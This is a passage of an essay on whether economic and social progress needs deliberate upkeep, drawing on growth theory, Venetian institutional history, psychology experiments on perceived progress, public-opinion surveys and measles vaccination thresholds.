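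During the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, scientists and craftsmen increasingly learned from each other. Engineers used new discoveries about air pressure and vacuums to improve the steam engine. Britain also had many mechanics skilled enough to build what inventors designed. Its Parliament gave people who stood to lose from new machines a place to bargain, but less power to block the machines.

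Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half of the prize for a 1992 model of creative destruction, in which firms with better products drive out the firms before them. The heart of the model is what a successful innovation is worth to its owner:

value of an innovation = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance that a rival displaces it)

If the profit is 10 a year, the interest rate 5 per cent and the chance of displacement 20 per cent, the innovation is worth 10 ÷ 0.25, or 40. The prospect of earning 40 leads firms to spend money on research. But their research also makes displacement more likely, which lowers the value of the next innovation, and the economy settles where these two effects balance.

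With the same numbers, a firm that could never be displaced would be worth 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200. It would gain 160 from a law that kept all rivals out, and it could spend much of that on lobbying. Every successful innovator has this motive to block later innovators.

In the model, firms may do too much research as well as too little. Inventors cannot charge for the knowledge that later products build on, so firms may do too little. But a slightly better product can take all of a rival's profit, which may lead firms to do too much. Whether a government should subsidise research depends on which effect is larger in a given industry.

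When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) announced the prize, John Hassler, the committee's chair, said that "economic growth cannot be taken for granted" and that people must uphold the mechanisms behind it. The committee's background paper named four threats to growth: a few companies dominating markets, restrictions on academic freedom, knowledge that spreads within regions but not worldwide, and obstruction by groups that expect to lose. Axios' *Three economists win Nobel for work on innovation and growth* (2025) noted that the award came amid worry about American science funding.

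If this account is right, research budgets, universities and competition law need upkeep. So does help for people who lose their jobs, as the committee member Anna Dreber Almenberg stressed in the Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel insights on growth* (2025). More than a tenth of American companies close every year, and workers who expect to be ruined when their company closes have good reason to side with its owners against new competitors.

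### Sewers, unions and public budgets

Life expectancy and incomes may have risen for different reasons. The demographer Samuel Preston calculated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. People at a given income were living much longer than before, which suggests that medicine and public health caused most of the increase.

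Historians have had a similar argument about Victorian Britain. In the 1970s Thomas McKeown, a doctor, attributed the fall in deaths mainly to better food, because tuberculosis and other infections had declined long before there were drugs to treat them. Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that the timing didn't fit this explanation. Wages were rising by the middle of the century, but life expectancy in the big towns improved clearly only from the 1870s, when councils began to spend heavily on sewers and clean water. He linked the spending to reforms in the late 1860s that gave many working men the vote. Until then, the small property owners who paid local taxes had often blocked such spending.

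Researchers still disagree about how much clean water contributed. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that filters and chlorine accounted for nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century. In 2022 Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees studied more cities with corrected data and found that filters reduced infant deaths by about a tenth, but that none of the cities' measures lowered total mortality much.

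Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan extend this kind of explanation to incomes and credit labour and independence movements with winning higher wages and public services. Their best evidence comes from places such as Kerala and Sri Lanka, where people lived long lives on low incomes after governments provided schools and clinics. It is harder to see how unions could have produced the new goods and methods that made high wages affordable.

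Public services need upkeep. In May 2000 bacteria from cattle manure got into a well in Walkerton, a small Canadian town. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. Everyone involved knew that chlorine kills bacteria, but the operators had for years added too little of it and falsified their records. A public inquiry found that the provincial government's budget cuts had made inspectors less likely to notice this.

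These accounts are partly compatible. Victorian councils could not have built sewers without engineers, and they might not have paid for them without new voters. Each account includes something that people can neglect, which is the first thing the complacency argument requires. But the accounts differ over whether the danger comes from people who stop paying attention or from people who benefit from doing damage.

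### How Venice opened and closed

Medieval Venice is a useful case because its records show who held office and who traded before and after its institutions changed. Its ruler, the Doge, was elected in theory, but Puga and Trefler point out in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that every Doge from 810 to 1032 was related to another. Then Byzantium reopened the eastern Mediterranean to Christian shipping, and trade enriched many new families. In 1032 a silk merchant became Doge after a revolt, and Doges could no longer appoint their successors.

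Trade grew faster after 1082, when the Byzantine emperor gave Venetians duty-free access to 23 ports in return for naval help. In 1171 a later emperor seized 10,000 Venetians living in his territory. The Doge sent a fleet to free them, but it came home in disarray and a mob killed him. The leading merchants used the opportunity to set up an elected parliament, the Great Council, and within twenty years the Doge could do almost nothing without its approval.

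A contract called the colleganza let people without money take part in overseas trade. An investor who stayed in Venice put up all the capital, took three-quarters of any profit and bore any loss. The merchant who made the voyage took the other quarter of the profit. A successful trip to Constantinople could more than double the capital, so a poor man who survived a few voyages could become rich.

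New wealth brought new people into politics. Puga and Trefler matched 8,178 names in the Great Council's lists to their families. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, while 50 new families held 13 per cent of the seats. The Falier, one of the city's founding families, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

The old families tried to stop this. Four motions to restrict membership of the Council failed between 1286 and 1296, but a fifth passed in February 1297 and gave control of the Council's elections to a smaller body that the old families dominated. Sitting members could easily keep their seats, while outsiders faced growing obstacles. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat in the Council could join it.

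The nobles then closed the best trade routes to commoners. The state took over the galleys, the fast ships that carried silk and spices, and auctioned the right to operate them only to nobles. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners took part in 51 per cent of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241–61, 27 per cent of those from 1310–23, and one of the 34 from 1324–42. Different notaries served different customers, which could distort the comparison, but commoners' share also fell from 16 to 3 per cent in the contracts of a single priest who worked as a notary throughout.

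Over the next two centuries an ever smaller group of noble families, joined by marriage, came to control the galleys. In 1506 one merchant told his son to conspire with the other operators to force down the price of wool in Valencia. They then conspired to raise it in Venice.

Venice did not become poor as a result. People shut out of the best trade moved into woollens, glass and printing, and by the middle of the sixteenth century industry mattered more to the city than shipping. The republic lasted until 1797. Puga and Trefler have no figures for average income, and plague and wars with Genoa would have hurt trade anyway. Their evidence on how an open institution closes is very good, but their evidence on whether closing it ends prosperity is much weaker.

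### Neglect by the many or capture by the few

The Venetians who lost their place in politics noticed at once, whereas Ortega thought people lose what they have inherited because they stop noticing that it needs care. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven companions forced their way into the Council chamber while an armed crowd waited outside. Somebody had overheard the plot, and the authorities executed all twelve that night. A larger revolt in 1310 failed partly because a storm kept its two columns from meeting. Few of the participants can have been complacent, even if, as some historians think, the revolts arose from personal grudges or feuds between clans.

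The nobles were losing seats to newcomers and acted to keep them, so they were not complacent either. After 1310 they set up a secret council with its own police and bought off likely opponents. By 1323 they had admitted 107 families without current seats, which helped to more than double the Council's size. Success did destroy the city's openness, as the complacency argument predicts, but it did so by making some families powerful enough to shut the others out, which didn't require anyone to believe that openness would last by itself.

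Neglect and capture leave different traces. When people neglect an institution, its budget shrinks or its staff go unreplaced, nobody gains much, and few people object. When a group captures one, it changes the rules in its favour, and the losers usually resist until somebody stops them. Reminding people how children used to die might save a neglected vaccination programme, but capture needs a different remedy. Boccono's followers needed more power, because a history lesson would not have moved the Venetian nobility.

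Capture and inattention can also work together. Suppose a trade privilege brings 20 families 4,000 ducats a year each and costs each of 100,000 residents one ducat. The city loses 20,000 ducats on balance, but each family will fight for the privilege, and hardly any resident will give up an evening to oppose it. Inattention then makes capture easier. This plausibly explains many tariffs and tax exemptions, though it was probably not the main problem in Venice, where the Council rejected closure four times in ten years before it gave in.

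Venetian merchants won a share of power because trade had made them rich and hard to ignore. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, warns that AI could take this kind of leverage away from most people. It argues that states and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does most of this work, governments could raise revenue without a healthy, educated or contented population, and voting might not be enough to protect people. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of them are not very accountable to their citizens. Norway, which was a firm democracy before it found oil, is a hopeful exception. Pensioners are another hopeful case, since they receive large sums without working, largely because they vote. The Nobel committee was more optimistic about AI, saying it could speed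 up the growth of useful knowledge. Both could be right, in which case knowledge would grow faster while most people had less say in its use.

### Golden ages and why they end

Two books from 2025 look for a general pattern in such endings. In *Peak Human*, the Swedish writer Johan Norberg studies seven golden ages, including Athens, Song China, Renaissance Italy and the modern English-speaking world. *Why Civilizations Flourish—and Fail* (Norberg, 2025) summarises his argument that all seven flourished because they were open to trade, foreigners and unfamiliar ideas. He argues that they declined when elites who had benefited from innovation tried to "pull the ladder up behind them", and when war or plague frightened people into trusting strongmen and persecuting dissenters. For example, when France and England attacked the Dutch Republic in 1672, a mob lynched its former leader, Johan de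 Witt, and Calvinist hard-liners purged the universities.

Venice fits the part about the ladder very well. It fits the part about fear less well, since the first attempts to close the Council came in 1286, when the city was thriving. The dates are also a problem for his argument, because Venetian painting and printing were at their best around 1500, almost two centuries after politics had closed. Either closure takes a very long time to harm creativity, or some kinds of creativity don't need open politics.

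Norberg blames pessimism rather than complacency. He thinks pessimism is "self-fulfilling" because people who expect to fail stop trying, so on his account a hopeful culture is part of the upkeep. But people in a declining society have good reason to be gloomy, and he gives little evidence that the gloom came before the decline.

The economist Paul Seabright raises a more basic objection in *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026). He compares Norberg's book to one that attributes a football team's success to its way of scoring goals and its later failure to its inability to keep scoring them. He argues that no society can simply decide to be open, and that Norberg does not explain why some were, or why Athens' golden age lasted less than a century and Rome's more than two. Norberg also chose cases that succeeded, and without comparing them to open societies that failed to flourish,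 he cannot show how much openness contributes.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, proposes a more specific mechanism in *How Progress Ends*. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the book, decentralised societies are better at exploring new technologies, while bureaucracy is needed to apply them on a large scale. The Soviet Union, for example, was good at copying steelworks but bad at inventing computers. Frey told Pethokoukis in *Why progress stops* that a technology eventually yields diminishing returns, and by then it has created established firms and vested interests that hinder the next one.

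The Venetian galleys partly support his view. Many small partnerships opened the trade, and the state later organised it into large convoys on fixed routes, which a few families came to control. But the law that kept commoners out of the auctions served those families and did nothing to make convoys more efficient. It was a deliberate seizure, so "failure to adapt" describes it poorly. The wider economy did not stagnate either, because capital and workers moved into industry.

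Frey's argument implies that maintaining an institution faithfully could do harm, because one suited to spreading steam engines may be bad at inventing electric motors. Citizens would then have to judge which institutions still work, which is much harder than remembering to fund them. The Gelber Prize jury's *How Progress Ends* gives the concentration of technology in a few American and Chinese hands as a possible example. *No guide for the future*, a review from the Brussels think tank FEPS, welcomes Frey's attack on the myth of unstoppable progress but objects that much past innovation relied on greed and exploited labour, so not all of its conditions are worth restoring.

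Some booms ended for reasons that neither book makes central. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, writes that until 1800, war, epidemics and natural disasters erased the gains from any period of growth within a few generations. Even careful citizens could not have kept the plague out of fourteenth-century Europe. On this account, complacency played a smaller part in ending those booms than it could play today, when governments can do something about epidemics.

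### Whether knowledge can be lost

The opposing view is that progress now largely sustains itself. Its main premise, which Deseret News' *Hope from the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics* (2025) draws from Mokyr, is that an idea does not get used up, and once somebody has it, others can learn and adapt it. The science writer Matt Ridley concluded in *The Rational Optimist* (2010) that innovation will continue as long as people are free to exchange goods and ideas somewhere. In his view, a government that suppresses innovation merely drives it abroad.

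Earlier societies did lose knowledge, or at least the use of it. Broadberry and Wallis note that ironworkers in northern China smelted with coke under the Song dynasty, some seven hundred years before Abraham Darby rediscovered the method in England. Dutch productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, skill and capital, rose by 0.64 per cent a year between 1540 and 1620, faster than Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution. It then fell for about forty years. The Dutch presumably still knew how to build ships and windmills, so productivity must also depend on things like peace and access to markets.

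Victorian Britain lost a working remedy for scurvy. The Royal Navy had almost eliminated the disease with lemon juice by the early nineteenth century, but in the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made voyages so short that few sailors noticed the difference. When polar explorers fell ill again, many doctors concluded that citrus had never been the cure, because they had known that lemons worked without knowing why. Chemists identified the vitamin around 1930, and it is hard to imagine medicine making the same mistake now. Mokyr's distinction therefore gives the optimists a good reason to think that modern knowledge is safer than older knowledge. It is also safer because far more copies of it exist, in far more countries.

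But people can lose the benefits of knowledge they still have. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, although Russian doctors knew at least as much medicine as before. It fell as the Soviet economy and much of its public order collapsed and drinking increased, and it took roughly two decades to recover.

Losses of that size have mostly been temporary. Argentina, the usual example of a rich country that failed, had about the same income per person as France in 1913. It has since fallen far behind France, but Argentines are still much richer than they were then. No country that industrialised has gone back to the living standards of 1800 and stayed there. But two centuries is a short time to judge by, and struggling countries could always trade with others and copy them, so this record is weak evidence about what would happen after a failure that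 affected every country.

Making further improvements takes more work than keeping existing ones. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and they found similar patterns in farming and medicine. A society that let its laboratories decline would keep its present chips and vaccines but wait much longer for better ones. This is closer to the return to stagnation that the Nobel committee warned about. Stagnation alone would be bad for a country as poor as Madagascar.

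## Experiments and surveys on how perceived progress affects effort

The complacency argument depends on the assumption that people who see things improving do less to keep them improving. Psychologists can test this directly, and their early experiments mostly supported it. But many of those experiments were very small, and larger studies have found weaker effects, no effect, or the opposite effect.

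### Dieters, students and gym-goers

The best-known experiments concern people's progress towards their own goals. Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, asked 45 female students who wanted to lose weight to colour in an arrow from their present weight to their ideal one. The scale ended at 5 pounds for some and at 25 for the rest. A gap of four pounds fills most of the short scale but little of the long one, and in a pilot study dieters who used the long scale felt they had made more progress. Each woman then chose a chocolate bar or an apple as a parting gift. Of the women with the long scale, 85 per cent chose the chocolate, compared with 58 per cent of those with the short one.

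In another of their experiments, 40 students wrote down how long they had studied the day before, on a form that still showed someone else's crossed-out answer, either "30 minutes" or "5 hours". Both groups had studied for about three hours, but those who saw "30 minutes" felt further ahead with their work and were keener to go out with friends or watch television (5.05 against 4.31 on a seven-point scale).

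People may also relax because of progress they only expect to make. Fishbach and Dhar stopped 52 people at the door of a university gym, and those on their way in wanted a fatty dinner more than those on their way out (3.58 against 2.88 on a five-point scale). The people going in also expected to gain more from their workout than the people coming out thought they had gained. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to testing the effect of a belief in inevitable progress, but hard exercise can dull the appetite, which might explain the difference in dinner preferences just as well.

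All these samples are tiny. If one or two of the dieters had chosen differently, chance could easily have explained the result.

### Two ways to read progress

A student who has worked all day may conclude that she must care about her degree, which is a reason to work tomorrow as well, or that she has done enough for now, which is a reason to go out. Fishbach and Dhar called the first a focus on commitment and the second a focus on progress. They asked 50 students to imagine studying hard, saving money or looking after their health, then asked half whether they would feel committed to the goal and half whether they would feel they had made progress. The students asked about progress thought they would be more likely to act against the goal afterwards (4.73 out of seven, against 3.97 for those asked about commitment). Within the progress group, students who felt they had made more progress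 were more inclined to act against the goal, while in the commitment group those who felt more committed were less inclined to.

A long fall in child deaths might persuade voters that their country looks after children, or that the problem is nearly solved.

Minjung Koo and Ayelet Fishbach tested how perceived progress affects giving in a 2008 field experiment with a Korean charity that was raising money for African children orphaned by AIDS. The campaign had reached half its target, and its letters stressed either the half already raised or the half still missing. Regular donors gave more when the letter stressed what was missing. People who had never given to the charity responded better when it stressed what others had already given, probably because this showed them that the cause was worth joining.

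In Korea, the bystanders were the ones whom progress encouraged. This fits poorly with the idea that assurance of success sustains people who are already at work and gives bystanders an excuse, as it seemed to do for King's marchers and his correspondent in Texas. But a half-finished appeal obviously still needs money, whereas King's correspondent thought equal rights would arrive anyway.

### Replications

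Moral licensing is a closely related effect, in which people who have done something good feel free to behave worse afterwards. In the original demonstration, people who had chosen a black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Psychologists later reported similar effects for green shopping, charity and cheating.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) randomly selected studies of licensing, in which doing one good thing makes people less likely to do another. They repeated the studies online with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Licensing appeared in 73 per cent of the 25 original findings but only 8 per cent of the replications. In 20 per cent of the replications, people who had done one good thing were more likely to do another, and the other 72 per cent showed no clear effect. If the true effects are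 as small as those in the replications, a typical original study had about an 11 per cent chance of detecting one. Because so many of the original results were nevertheless positive, journals probably published the studies that found an effect by chance and left out the rest.

Licensing may still occur when other people can see what someone does. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect (2025)*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, compared studies in which participants were observed with studies in which they were not. After a correction for unpublished failures, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations when participants were observed, which psychologists usually call medium, and −0.01 when they were not. People may relax because they have earned a good reputation with others, which would explain why online replications fail. The two groups of studies also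 differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If licensing does depend on being observed, it should have little influence on how people vote, since they vote in secret.

Good deeds don't reliably lead to more good deeds either. Ferguson (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, found such consistency only in "foot-in-the-door" studies, where someone agrees to a small request for help and then receives a larger one. Researchers have proposed many conditions that might determine whether licensing or consistency occurs. One proposal is that people stay consistent after a costly good deed but relax after a free one. Donnelly and colleagues consider the matter poorly understood, and their results give little reason to trust any of these proposals yet.

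### News about science and the climate

Studies of progress made by other people test the complacency argument better, since most citizens did nothing to bring down child mortality. In *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014), Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens had participants read one of two versions of an invented newspaper article. One described science as advancing fast enough to deal with disease and climate change, with electric cars and floating cities on the way. The other described the same advances as too slow.

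*Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012), a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the experiments, gives the figures. In one experiment with 41 students, those who read that science was advancing fast had weaker environmental attitudes and intentions than the others (5.15 against 5.95 out of seven, a difference of about one standard deviation). They also chose fewer organic products on an imaginary shopping trip (1.95 against 3.10 out of six), though this difference could more easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 84 people imagined running a polluting factory and decided what percentage of the time to use its expensive filters. Those who had read the article that was confident about progress chose 70 per cent, while those who had read the doubtful one chose 83 per cent.

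Meijers and Rutjens argued that people need to feel the world is orderly, and can get this feeling either by acting themselves or by trusting something powerful, such as God or science. They thought this need, rather than a calculation that help was unnecessary, explained the readers' choices. Readers of the doubtful article did report a stronger sense that life is random. When participants first recalled an event they had fully controlled, the two articles no longer led to different choices about the filters. If this explanation is right, people might neglect upkeep because progress calms them, whatever they think the neglect would lead to.

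The experiment had no neutral article, so nobody can tell whether confidence in science reduced effort or doubt increased it. An effect of one standard deviation from one short article is also implausibly large, and small samples often produce exaggerated estimates.

In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding used the real news that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. In their main experiment, they gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the pace of progress on emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did, and it motivated them less to act. It also didn't make them feel more capable of solving the problem, though that was the main hope for such messages. Because the comparison was with the pessimistic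 message, some of the difference in motivation may come from bad news motivating people.

A larger study found no such effect. In *Good news about good news*, Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues (2024) gave 2,001 Americans a quiz on climate change. Most underestimated recent progress, and 92 per cent underestimated how far the cost of solar power had fallen. The researchers then gave some participants the right answers to up to three of the questions and measured six outcomes, including worry, willingness to pay higher taxes, and how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a climate charity. On average, the corrections changed none of the six. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance. Their method also gave participants fewer clues about the responses expected of them than Hornsey and Fielding's, which asked people how the message affected them and so invited them to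 report an effect.

However, the good news did not make the participants any more confident that the world would cut its emissions in time. The experiment therefore shows that a few encouraging facts do little harm or good, which is reassuring for anyone who writes about progress. It cannot show what would happen if people became convinced that the problem was on its way to being solved. That question is still open, and it matters more to the complacency argument.

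### After Obama's election

Barack Obama's victory in November 2008 let researchers study how people responded to a real sign of progress. Kaiser, Drury and colleagues (2009), in *The ironic consequences of Obama's election*, surveyed 74 students at the University of Washington in the ten days before the election and again in the week after it. On seven-point scales, the students' belief that America had made racial progress rose from 5.41 to 5.78. Their belief that the country still had further to go fell from 5.31 to 4.65 (0.61 standard deviations), and their support for policies such as affirmative action and school desegregation fell from 4.50 to 4.25 (0.22 standard deviations). More than four-fifths of the students had supported Obama, so they were unlikely to have been looking for a reason to oppose these policies.

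The overall pattern fits the complacency argument better than the details do. Students who came to see more racial progress were no more likely than the others to withdraw support from the policies, but those who came to think that less remained to be done did tend to withdraw it. Believing that a job is nearly finished may therefore matter more than believing that it has gone well. One of the three questions on racial progress asked whether the 2008 election itself showed progress, so its answers were bound to change when Obama won. The study also had no comparison group, so other events in those weeks could have affected the answers.

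Later studies disagreed about how racial attitudes changed after the election. According to McDermott (2013), some found little change, some found that attitudes polarised by party, and some found that negative stereotypes of black people declined. During the 2010s white Democrats became much more supportive of policies to help black Americans. Support for such policies may have dipped briefly in 2008, but any dip clearly did not last among the kind of people Kaiser and colleagues had surveyed.

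### When success attracts help

Charities often secure large gifts before they announce a campaign, and they seem to be right to do so. In a 2002 field experiment, John List and David Lucking-Reiley sent 3,000 households letters asking for money to buy computers for a university research centre. The share of the money reported as already raised varied by letter, from 10 to 67 per cent. Letters with the highest figure brought in nearly six times as much as those with the lowest. The result is more persuasive than survey ratings because people were giving their own money.

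A gift to a fund that is two-thirds full is more likely to result in a computer than a gift to one that has barely started, which raises its value in the formula for what acting is worth. Chiancone and colleagues also point out that someone who likes to join in may find it easier, or even pleasant, to contribute once many others have.

But a fundraising campaign has an end point, while the maintenance of a water system never ends, so people cannot feel that one last push will get it done. The research on personal goals has the same limitation, because most of it concerns goals that people can reach. Perceived progress might well speed up the building of a waterworks without helping to keep it in repair.

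*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages about climate change on 31,324 Americans. One of the most effective gave examples of activists who had won, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in passing a major climate law, and told readers that taking part would make them happier. Compared with no message, it raised scores for public advocacy by 10 percentage points (0.30 standard deviations) and for political advocacy by 6 points (0.16). Public advocacy included sharing a video and promising to attend a march, while political advocacy included signing petitions and writing to representatives. Follow-up tests suggested that the message worked mainly by convincing people that collective action succeeds, although the promise of happiness helped.

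Promises make up a good part of those scores, and they are easier to give than money or time. When the researchers counted only actual letters and donations, other messages did best. An appeal to patriotism produced the most letters, and an appeal to keep America's nature pure raised the most money. Only a quarter of the participants answered a follow-up two weeks later, too few to show whether the effects lasted.

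Convincing people that action works does not always get them to act. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025), the interventions designed to show that climate action is effective persuaded people that it is, but did not lead them to act. Sinclair called this surprising, because in earlier surveys the people who thought their actions had an impact also intended to do more. The surveys may have found this because people who are already active come to believe that what they do matters. Messages about why climate change mattered to people's own families and friends worked better.

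Pessimistic messages also have mixed effects, so both pessimists and optimists can find support in the evidence. In another large comparison of climate messages, frightening ones made people more likely to share climate information online but less willing to put effort into planting trees, according to the research team's article in Scientific American.

Goldwert and colleagues used success stories, such as that of the Sunrise Movement, a possible cause of progress and a movement that readers can join. The studies by Hornsey and Fielding and by Chiancone and colleagues used news of a trend, such as emissions levelling off. This difference may be why only the success stories clearly increased activism, but the studies differed in many other ways too. A fair test would show everyone the same chart of falling emissions, tell half of them who brought emissions down, and then ask both groups for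 money or time.

### Whether people believe in progress

If seeing progress did make people complacent, it could affect only the few people who see it. In Gapminder's 2017 survey, few people knew how far extreme poverty had fallen, and on twelve such questions they averaged about two correct answers, compared with the four expected from guessing. Only 13 per cent knew that at least 80 per cent of the world's one-year-olds had been vaccinated against some disease. In the same year, the polling company Ipsos asked more than 26,000 people in 28 countries about extreme poverty, and 52 per cent thought it had risen, while 20 per cent knew it had fallen.

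People are just as gloomy about the direction of the world. In a 2015 YouGov poll, 6 per cent of Americans, 4 per cent of Germans and 10 per cent of Swedes thought the world was getting better. China was an exception, at 41 per cent. People are much more cheerful about their own lives. In an Ipsos survey at the end of 2024, about seven in ten people expected the next year to be better for them than the last, though most thought the past year had been bad for their country.

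In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected surveys going back to 1949 and covering 60 countries, and found that most people thought morality was declining. But people's answers to questions about the present, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before, hardly changed from decade to decade. If morality had been declining, those answers should have got worse.

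Mastroianni and Gilbert attributed the illusion of moral decline to biases in attention and memory. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, which makes the present look bad, and the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. As this explanation predicts, people saw much less decline among those they knew personally, and little or none in the years before they were born.

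One weakness in this evidence is that people may judge each decade by a different standard. In 2018, David Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found that standards can shift easily. They showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. As the experimenters gradually made blue dots rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the experimenters warned them or paid them to be consistent. In similar experiments, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject innocent research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

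If people widen their definition of disrespect in the same way, their answers about respect could stay the same even as their treatment improves. A similar widening may explain why Sweden's poverty line is now so high. Some widening is reasonable, since a rich country has the resources to treat lesser hardships as problems. It also works against complacency, because people who keep finding something wrong have a reason to keep working. Macaulay expected twentieth-century farm workers to keep finding fault in much the same way.

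But the widening can hurt maintenance by drawing attention away from it. A health department that has nearly eliminated cholera may move its best staff to the next problem, which makes sense only if someone still maintains the drains.

So few people in Europe or America believe in progress that explicit optimism cannot explain much neglect by the general public. It could still matter among the people who set budgets. When Rosling asked an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos the question about extreme poverty, 61 per cent got it right. Leaders may be more open to this kind of complacency than voters, but nobody has shown that those who know about progress spend less on maintaining it. The best-informed people in Ipsos's survey were, however, the most hopeful about the future, while only 17 per cent of those who answered none of its questions correctly expected the world to be better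 off in fifteen years.

### Gloomy people who take things for granted

Surveys that ask whether the world is getting better or worse do not measure whether people take past progress for granted. People can believe the world is falling apart and still take running water for granted. Ortega accused his spoiled heirs of not noticing what they had inherited, and they could have been pessimists too.

There is some evidence that people overlook what helps them. In 2016 Shai Davidai and Thomas Gilovich compared obstacles to headwinds and advantages to tailwinds. A cyclist riding into the wind notices it constantly, but soon forgets a wind at her back. In their studies, Democrats and Republicans each thought the electoral map favoured the other party, and football fans remembered their team's hard fixtures better than its easy ones.

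The political scientist Suzanne Mettler found something similar with public services. In a 2008 survey of Americans, 44 per cent of people receiving Social Security pensions and 40 per cent of those on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, said they had never used a government social programme. Some of them may have taken the phrase to mean welfare for the poor, or felt that they had paid for their pensions. But people who do not connect a benefit with the government may not think of defending the programme that provides it.

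A better survey would ask what people expect to happen with and without upkeep. Suppose that four people estimate the chance that their town's tap water will still be safe in twenty years, first if the town keeps paying for repairs and then if it halves the repair budget:

| Respondent | Is the world getting better? | Chance with full budget | Chance with half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
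| Believes progress is inevitable | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Believes progress depends on effort | Yes | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gloomy, but trusts the tap | No | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Gloomy, and worries about the pipes | No | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Pollsters usually ask the question in the second column, which would group the first two people together and the last two together. The final column, which shows who is likely to attend a meeting about the repair budget, pairs them differently. If many people were like the third person, Ortega would be right about them even though they had no faith in progress.

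Even this survey would miss people who never think about the pipes, because the question would remind them. Researchers could first ask an open question, such as what might go badly wrong in the town over the next twenty years, and count how many people mention the water. They could then divide the participants at random into three groups and give the first no information, the second only a reminder that the pipes exist, and the third an account of what repairs prevent. Afterwards everyone would receive real money and decide how much of it to give to a fund for the waterworks. If the reminder alone raised donations as much as the full account did, the problem would be inattention. If only the full account raised them, people would have been wrong about how much the water depends on repairs. If neither did, the cause might be free riding or distrust of whoever runs the fund.

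## Whether success led to neglect in vaccination, democracy and aid

Three recent reversals provide a rougher version of that test. Measles has returned to countries that had got rid of it, democracy has weakened where it looked secure, and rich governments have cut aid that helped keep children alive. After the measles figures for 2025 came out, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that "measles does not forgive complacency", in remarks quoted in Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026). But people also stop maintaining things for other reasons, and each should leave different traces:

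| Why upkeep falls | What people believe | What they do when the harm returns |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The gain is safe without their effort | Resume the effort |
| Distrust | The effort is harmful or useless | Carry on as before |
| Lack of access | The effort is worthwhile but out of reach | Look for help and often fail to get it |
| Deliberate choice | Something else matters more | Carry on unless the harm reaches them |

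### How many people must be immune to stop measles

Before vaccination became widespread, almost every child caught measles, and it killed about 2.6 million people a year. Let R be the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For measles, the usual estimates are 12 to 18. If a share *p* of the population is immune, one case infects only R × (1 − *p*) people on average. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which happens when

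*p* > 1 − 1/R

With an R of 12 the threshold is 92 per cent, and with an R of 18 it is 94 per cent. Near the threshold, a small difference in immunity can determine whether an outbreak fades or grows. If R is 15 and 95 per cent of people are immune, 100 cases lead to 75 more, then 56. If 90 per cent are immune, 100 cases lead to 150, then 225.

Two doses of the measles vaccine protect about 97 per cent of the people who get them, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). Health agencies usually aim to vaccinate 95 per cent of children, which leaves almost no margin because it makes only about 92 per cent of all children immune.

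The formula also assumes that people mix evenly, which they don't. Suppose nine schools vaccinate 99 per cent of their pupils and a tenth school of the same size vaccinates 59 per cent. The average is 95 per cent, but a case in the tenth school would infect about six others. Canada's long outbreak persisted mainly in such under-vaccinated communities, according to Health Policy Watch's *Canada loses measles elimination status*.

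### Why self-interest stops short of the threshold

Each vaccinated child also protects other children, so a parent can benefit from vaccination without taking part in it. Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, worked out what would happen if every parent cared only about her own child. Let *r* be the risk she sees in the vaccine divided by the risk she sees in catching measles. She vaccinates if her child's chance of ever catching measles without the vaccine is greater than *r*. That chance shrinks as more children are vaccinated, and at the threshold it reaches zero. Just below the threshold, then, even a tiny risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk of going without it. Coverage settles where the two are equal:

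coverage = 1 − 1/(R × (1 − *r*))

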